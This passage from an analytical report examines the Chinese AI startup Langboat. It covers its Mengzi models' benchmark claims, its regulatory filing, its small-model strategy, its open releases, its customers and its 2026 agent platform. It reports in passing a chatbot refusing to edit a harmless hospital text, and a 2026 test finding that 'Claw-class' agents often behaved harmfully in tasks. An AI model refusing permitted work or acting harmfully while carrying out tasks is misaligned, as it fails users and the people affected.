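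The biggest gap in the evidence is that Langboat doesn't give the model's size, and Zhou's argument about small models depends on it. In July, Baichuan's 13-billion-parameter model had scored 53.6, and the 6-billion version of ChatGLM2 had scored 51.7, almost 20 points below the main ChatGLM2 entry. If Mengzi reached 71.5 with about ten billion parameters, that was a remarkable result for a small model. More likely, Langboat entered a much larger model or trained its entry heavily on exam-style material. A customer buying the lightweight version couldn't tell whether the score applied to it.

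A high C-Eval score also didn't guarantee a good assistant. ChatGLM2's entry had beaten GPT-4 on C-Eval and practically tied with Mengzi. In November 2023, L-Squared and Zhang tried the public version of ChatGLM2, which may have differed from the C-Eval entry, on office tasks. They asked it for blog topics about climate change in China, then for an outline of the first topic, and got an outline about AI in education.

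### SuperCLUE

Langboat also cites "excellent" results on SuperCLUE, without a score, a date or a model version. SuperCLUE comes from the group behind CLUE, the benchmark an earlier Mengzi model topped in 2021. In a May post translated by Jeffrey Ding, CLUE (2023) describes SuperCLUE's three parts: general abilities such as dialogue, logic and code; features of Chinese such as idioms and poetry; and more than 50 academic and professional subjects. One question tests whether a model understands that a man who answers a compliment with 哪里哪里 ("It's nothing") is being modest.

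At that stage SuperCLUE was another multiple-choice test, and CLUE acknowledged that it might not capture how models handle open questions. Its results differed considerably from C-Eval's. GPT-4 was 23 points ahead of the best Chinese model, iFlytek's SparkDesk, and GPT-3.5 was 13 ahead. By April 2024 the test had 2,194 questions, and four AI models graded written answers from 1 to 5, according to Ding's newsletter, ChinAI (2024). An undated SuperCLUE result could therefore come from either kind of test.

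Outside accounts give Mengzi little support here. Ding lists the companies whose models had regularly reached the top three among Chinese entries over the previous year: Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Baichuan, Moonshot and MiniMax. Langboat is not among them, though Mengzi could have done respectably and still missed the top three. L-Squared and Zhang criticized the test itself, saying that its method lacked transparency and that its November ranking of Ernie Bot above GPT-4 in one category didn't match their experience.

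### The government filing

Langboat presents its registration with China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, alongside its test results. The registration code, Beijing-MengZiGPT-20231205, suggests a filing in Beijing on 5 December 2023.

The requirement came from new rules on generative AI. The regulator and six other government bodies issued them on 10 July, after publishing a draft in April, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2023). The Interim Measures, in force from 15 August, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They require providers to use lawfully obtained training data and to keep out prohibited content, such as calls to overthrow the state. Under Article 17, any service able to influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file details of its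 algorithm. Xie and Zhao (2023), of the law firm Han Kun, call these two steps the core regulatory requirement for such products.

The rules exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), also of Han Kun, thought this would greatly lighten the burden on developers and reassure businesses that wanted AI for internal work. Under the exemption, Langboat could develop Mengzi GPT and supply it for a bank's internal use before the filing. Filing mattered for a public launch, and Langboat opened the second version to the public in January 2024, about a month after the date in the code.

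Langboat was neither especially early nor late in registering Mengzi GPT. Pandaily's *China Approves the First Batch of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* reports that the first eight providers, including Baidu and Zhipu, got permission on 31 August. A second group of 11 followed in November. TMTPost's *Another 14 AI Large Models in Third Batch Registered With Regulator* (2024) lists Mengzi GPT among several products whose filings had been announced by the end of 2023, and reports more than 40 approvals by late January.

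The filing is very weak evidence of quality, because the assessment concerns security and a service can pass it without being good at anything difficult. The January group included a recruitment site's tool for rewriting CVs and a shopping site's question-answering bot. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had been filed, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). Caution about prohibited content can even make a model less useful. When L-Squared and Zhang asked ChatGLM to edit a harmless introduction to a Beijing hospital, it refused until they removed a mention of the Cultural Revolution.

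## Smaller models, open source and industry customers: the route he recommended

Langboat sold Mengzi GPT mainly to businesses, and Zhou thought other Chinese startups should also look for business customers. Cheng quoted him in China Daily in March 2023 advising them not to "chase large models and burn money". He said it was more affordable to train a model for several tens of millions of yuan and then tailor services to customers. He advised against trying to surpass OpenAI in every area "for now" and recommended starting with a niche market.

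Zhou's reasoning was mostly financial. A startup that puts all its money into one giant model may run out before it has anything to sell, while a company with a cheaper model can start earning sooner. But this only works if customers prefer a specialised model to a general one from a bigger company, and Zhou offered no evidence that they would. He also didn't say what would need to change before a startup should compete with OpenAI directly.

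### What several tens of millions of yuan would buy

Thirty million yuan, near the bottom of Zhou's range for his affordable alternative, was worth about 4.4 million dollars in March 2023. At face value, that is close to the 4.6 million dollars his 2021 slides gave as the cost of training GPT-3, the kind of giant model he was warning against.

The comparison is misleading, because the GPT-3 figure covers one successful training run and leaves out staff and data. Zhang Xin, co-founder of a company that supplies computing power, gave a much higher estimate even for a single run. He told Lin (2023), in *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days*, that it would take a month on a thousand chips and cost more than 12 million dollars. That is about 16 dollars per chip per hour, several times what cloud companies charged, so his estimate may have included buying hardware.

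The hedge fund High-Flyer did buy its own hardware. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023) reports that it invested a billion yuan in a computing cluster with about 10,000 A100 chips, or about 100,000 yuan per chip. At that price, 30 million yuan would buy 300 chips. The table shows estimates of what those chips could do, using the same rule of thumb and 40 per cent efficiency as before. The middle row is for a model that Langboat released in 2024, with an assumed trillion tokens of training text.

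| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Time on 300 A100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 97 days |
| Mengzi3-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 24 days |
| A smaller startup model | 10 billion | 200 billion | 4 days |

A startup would have struggled to buy that many chips for the money in 2023. American export controls had made A100s scarce in China, and Zhang Xin said the price of training chips had risen by more than 25 per cent in the first half of the year. Thirty engineers at a million yuan each would cost another 30 million yuan a year.

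Yu estimated that getting started would cost 50 million yuan and each training run about 10 million, so 80 million would cover the start and three runs. Zhou's "several tens of millions" was a sensible budget for a model of around ten billion parameters, with some room for mistakes, but it was very tight for a model the size of GPT-3.

### Langboat's open models

A startup can save most of this money by starting from a model that someone else has already trained. Langboat had tried this in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, by adapting BLOOM, a multilingual model from an international research project, to Chinese. BLOOM has a vocabulary of 250,880 tokens because it covers dozens of languages. For *bloom-1b4-zh*, Langboat kept only 46,145 of them, chosen using Chinese text. Each token has its own parameters, so the cut reduced the model from about 1.7 billion parameters to 1.4 billion and saved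 GPU memory. Langboat also made a larger Chinese adaptation, *bloom-6b4-zh*.

The same year, Langboat released the T5 model that it had trained on 301 prompts. Proginn's *孟子T5预训练生成模型-中文-base-多任务* (2024), a repost of the company's description, puts it first in August 2022 on two CLUE leaderboards for models given few or no examples of a task. So three months before ChatGPT, Langboat had a small model that could do some new tasks without separate fine-tuning.

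| Open model | Released | Parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mengzi-T5, multi-task version | 2022 | 0.22 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| bloom-1b4-zh | 2022 | 1.4 billion | BLOOM RAIL 1.0 |
| bloom-6b4-zh | 2022 | 6.4 billion | BLOOM RAIL 1.0 |
| Mengzi3-13B | March 2024 | 13 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Mengzi3-8B | By June 2024 | 8 billion | Free commercial use |

Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change and sell the software with few conditions. The BLOOM licence also permits commercial use but prohibits a list of harmful purposes. For Mengzi3-13B, Langboat also asked people not to use the model in an internet service without the proper security review and government filing.

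Langboat's *Mengzi3-13B-Base* uses the architecture of Llama, the open-weight model family from the American company Meta. Langboat writes that it "continued" training on a trillion or more tokens of multilingual text, which suggests that the company started from existing parameters, but it doesn't name their source. In Langboat's own comparison, the model ranked ahead of nine others on general knowledge and on Chinese. It scored 63.1 per cent on school mathematics, well behind the 72.3 per cent of Zhipu's ChatGLM3, which has less than half as many parameters. It came fourth on coding among the seven models that had coding scores.

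The 8-billion-parameter model that followed looks considerably better. The table gives percentages from Langboat's *Mengzi3-8B-Base*. The competing models shown were also free to download.

| Test | Mengzi3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B | Qwen1.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.7 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 66.6 |
| Chinese knowledge (CMMLU) | 77.5 | 74.8 | 73.1 | 49.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.3 | 73.7 | 62.5 | 50.0 |
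| Coding (HumanEval) | 48.8 | 41.4 | 36.0 | 36.6 |
| Coding (MBPP) | 43.2 | 61.1 | 37.4 | 34.2 |

If these numbers hold up, Langboat could still compete with far richer companies at this model size in 2024. Its closest rival, Yi from Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI, was only a few points behind on the first three tests and 18 points ahead on the last. Because Yi is free, a lead this small isn't much to build a business on.

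Mengzi3-8B fits Zhou's old idea of a lightweight model. Langboat says it needs less than 16 gigabytes of graphics memory and runs on a MacBook or a gaming card. One of the cards Langboat names, the RTX 4070 Ti, has only 12 gigabytes, so the owner would have to compress the model first.

Few people seem to have adopted the 13-billion-parameter model. On Langboat's Hugging Face page, it had 12 downloads in a month, while the chat version of the 8-billion-parameter model had about 8,000 and the small Chinese BLOOM had 2,410. Developers in China can also get the Mengzi3 models elsewhere, so these counts miss some users. The page shows no new or updated model after September 2024.

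In its notes to Mengzi3-8B, Langboat says that open models help innovation and the digital economy, though Zhou himself is not known to have spoken in favour of open source. Langboat also refers companies that want more stability or a larger model to the 13-billion-parameter version, so the free releases probably served partly as advertising.

### Customers in finance and manufacturing

Langboat had the most to show in finance. It lists Hithink RoyalFlush, a financial information company, as a customer for extracting facts from text, matching texts and recognising what a user wants. It also set up a joint laboratory with the fund manager China AMC, which used Langboat's software to detect negative news. Outside finance, it supplied Huawei with translation, the data company DataStory with marketing copy, and the publisher COL with a writing aid for novelists.

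These are narrow jobs, and companies were paying for most of them before chatbots became popular. They fit Zhou's argument fairly well, because a fund manager that wants warnings about bad news doesn't need a model that can also write poems, and it may not want its documents to leave its own computers.

The only measured result is for the investment bank CICC, where Langboat says its machine translation made translators 40 per cent more efficient. If that means 40 per cent more text per hour, each page takes about 29 per cent less time. Langboat doesn't say how many translators took part or what they used before. A buyer would learn more from a comparison with a good general translation system, which Langboat has to beat, than from one with unaided work.

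The partnership with AInnovation has even less evidence behind it. When Langboat and AInnovation signed the deal in March 2023, Zhou told Sinovation Ventures that businesses in finance, marketing and the creative industries were already using Mengzi. AInnovation was also developing its own industrial model, and neither company appears to have published results from the models they planned to build together. Kai-Fu Lee had ties to both companies, so the deal is weak evidence of demand from independent manufacturers.

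That June, Langboat joined an alliance to promote GPT-style models in industry. The English headline of Langboat's launch announcement (Langboat, 2023) gives the leading roles to Langboat and Zhou Hongyi's company 360. The Chinese text lists 360, the Internet Society of China and a government research institute as the organisers, and Langboat as one of several participants, which also included Zhipu, Huawei Cloud and SenseTime. The alliance planned to recruit 100 industry partners and 1,000 application partners and serve a million customers. In its announcement, Langboat didn't say how or by when, and no results have been found.

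Other companies were struggling to win business customers that spring. Lin reports that 79 Chinese models with more than a billion parameters had come out by 28 May 2023, but SenseTime, one of the country's best-known AI companies, had just over ten customers for its large models. A bank's representative worried about wrong answers, data security and cost. Dai Wenyuan, who runs the AI company Fourth Paradigm, said that not every customer could afford a very large model, which supports Zhou's case for smaller ones.

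The manufacturers Lin spoke to were less encouraging. Several founders wanted to work with an AI company to learn its methods and then build their own teams. One supplier said it would never stay with an AI company for long because the price was too high. A startup in Zhou's position could train the model and win the customer, as he recommended, and still lose the customer after the first project.

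### Two companies that aimed higher

Lee announced a much more ambitious company in the same article that quotes Zhou's advice. Project AI 2.0, which became 01.AI, was to be a global company with its own AI platform and office software. Lee told Cheng that the opportunity was ten times bigger than the mobile internet had been. Lee believed a strong general platform would let companies rewrite the applications in every field. If he was right, a startup that settled for one niche early would miss the most valuable part of the business.

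High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, rejected Zhou's route more completely. In May 2023 he told Yu that his new company, DeepSeek, would pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and would not build industry models or applications. He thought language models were probably a necessary step, and said DeepSeek would study what made GPT-4 work while trying to reproduce it. Liang expected both large companies and startups to have their own models by 2024 at the latest, since OpenAI had shown the way and much of the research was public.

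Liang thought startups still had a chance in applications. He said they were struggling at that stage because they didn't control the industries they wanted to serve, but that the scattered needs of those industries suited small, flexible companies. He also expected applications to keep getting easier to build, so a startup could enter at any time in the next twenty years. This is a good argument against hurrying into a niche, at least for a company that can wait.

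High-Flyer could afford it because it managed around 100 billion yuan and already owned those 10,000 A100s. Liang admitted that he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for the research, and that venture investors were reluctant because they wanted products and a way to sell their shares. He also said that copying a known model from public papers and code was cheap, but that research needed many experiments, which required far more chips and better people. That difference matters for Zhou's budget.

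Zhou was advising companies that had no hedge fund to finance them. Someone in the position of Lu Zhiwu, a professor who builds generative models, could not "burn money". Lu met more than 150 investors and told Li and Xiao, in *Everybody's talking about LLM, but is anyone making sense?*, that the investors kept asking how he would make money.

### After the boom

Free general models arrived within months. By that summer, Alibaba had released a model with seven billion parameters that any company with up to 100 million monthly users could use for free, according to *China's LLMs Open Up*. Baichuan, a startup founded by the creator of the search engine Sogou, released one with 13 billion. Zhou's budget could pay for models of either size. A startup could now download such a model and spend the tens of millions of yuan on customers instead, but so could its competitors. In November, Robin Li,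 Baidu's chief executive, called building so many models an "enormous waste of social resources" (Confino, 2023). Baidu had its own large model to sell to companies that stopped building theirs.

The free models later became far stronger. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) dates a new phase in Chinese open source to January 2025, when DeepSeek broke through. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who wrote in November 2025 that DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi were becoming household names. Many Chinese companies had needed only six months to roughly match the best open models, and some had started building general models only after DeepSeek's success.

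This is the most serious problem for Zhou's advice. A small model trained on financial text has to beat a free general model that a bank can run on its own computers and fine-tune with its own records. The specialised model may still be cheaper to run or better at one task, but its maker has to pay for all of its training.

Lee drew the same conclusion for his own company. In his 2025 Bloomberg interview, he said startups should build on the technology giants' open models and focus on applications, because they couldn't match the giants' resources. By then, 01.AI was taking the best open models, training them further and installing them for business customers who wanted to keep control of their data. Two and a half years after announcing Project AI 2.0, Lee was recommending a route close to Zhou's, except that startups no longer needed to train their own base models.

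Many of the other companies that began in 2023 fared badly. ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)* summarises a 2026 article on why talented young researchers were returning to large technology companies. One reason the article gives is the collapse of the 2023 boom in model startups. Zhou's warning about money was probably good advice for most founders.

But the companies that ignored Zhou's advice and survived did extremely well. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and MiniMax was worth about 228 billion yuan by the end of May, according to DoNews (2026). Moonshot was about to complete a funding round that valued it at more than 20 billion dollars. It had raised 37.6 billion yuan in total, more than a thousand times the 30 million at the low end of what Zhou's advice implied.

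The high valuations of the leading model companies show that investors expect large profits from general models, but the profits may not come. Huanqiu reports that Zhipu had revenue of only 724 million yuan in 2025, and compares the leading model companies with four Chinese computer-vision firms that were the stars of the previous AI boom. Only SenseTime and CloudWalk managed to list, and both were still losing money in 2025. One of the two that failed to list was Megvii, whose chief executive had complained in the China Daily article about pressure on Chinese AI companies to make money quickly. Even DeepSeek, which began with its founder's money, was reportedly about to take investment from a state fund.

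### Langboat in 2026

Langboat still sells to companies. It now describes its main products as a searchable knowledge base, a meeting assistant and tools for building agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. The investors it names had all joined by March 2023, so either none have joined since or the company hasn't updated the list.

The knowledge base illustrates how the business has changed. In 2021, Langboat trained a model on financial text to give it financial knowledge. A knowledge base can instead retrieve information from the customer's documents, which stay outside the model and can change every day without retraining. This makes the service more useful, but it also makes the model easier to replace with someone else's.

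Langboat's agent platform, LangClaw, connects to a company's sales records, accounts and office chat. Langboat says in *LangClaw Enterprise Digital Workforce Platform* that the platform cuts the time needed for a business report from three hours to ten minutes and reduces manual involvement by 80 per cent. It names no customer for these figures and doesn't say how long a person needs to check the result. Checking matters because an agent can change records or send messages as well as write a wrong answer. A Chinese government institute's 2026 test of "Claw-class" agents, included in ChinAI's roundup, found that they mostly followed the rules on content but often behaved harmfully in other ways. LangClaw's name suggests that it belongs to this group, though ChinAI gives no result for it. Langboat says it runs agents in isolated environments and records what they do.

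No later statement has been found in which Zhou revised his 2023 advice. Langboat still calls its Mengzi models "fully self-developed" and presents them as the basis of its products. However, its description of LangClaw doesn't mention Mengzi and lists the choice of model among the things a customer can configure.
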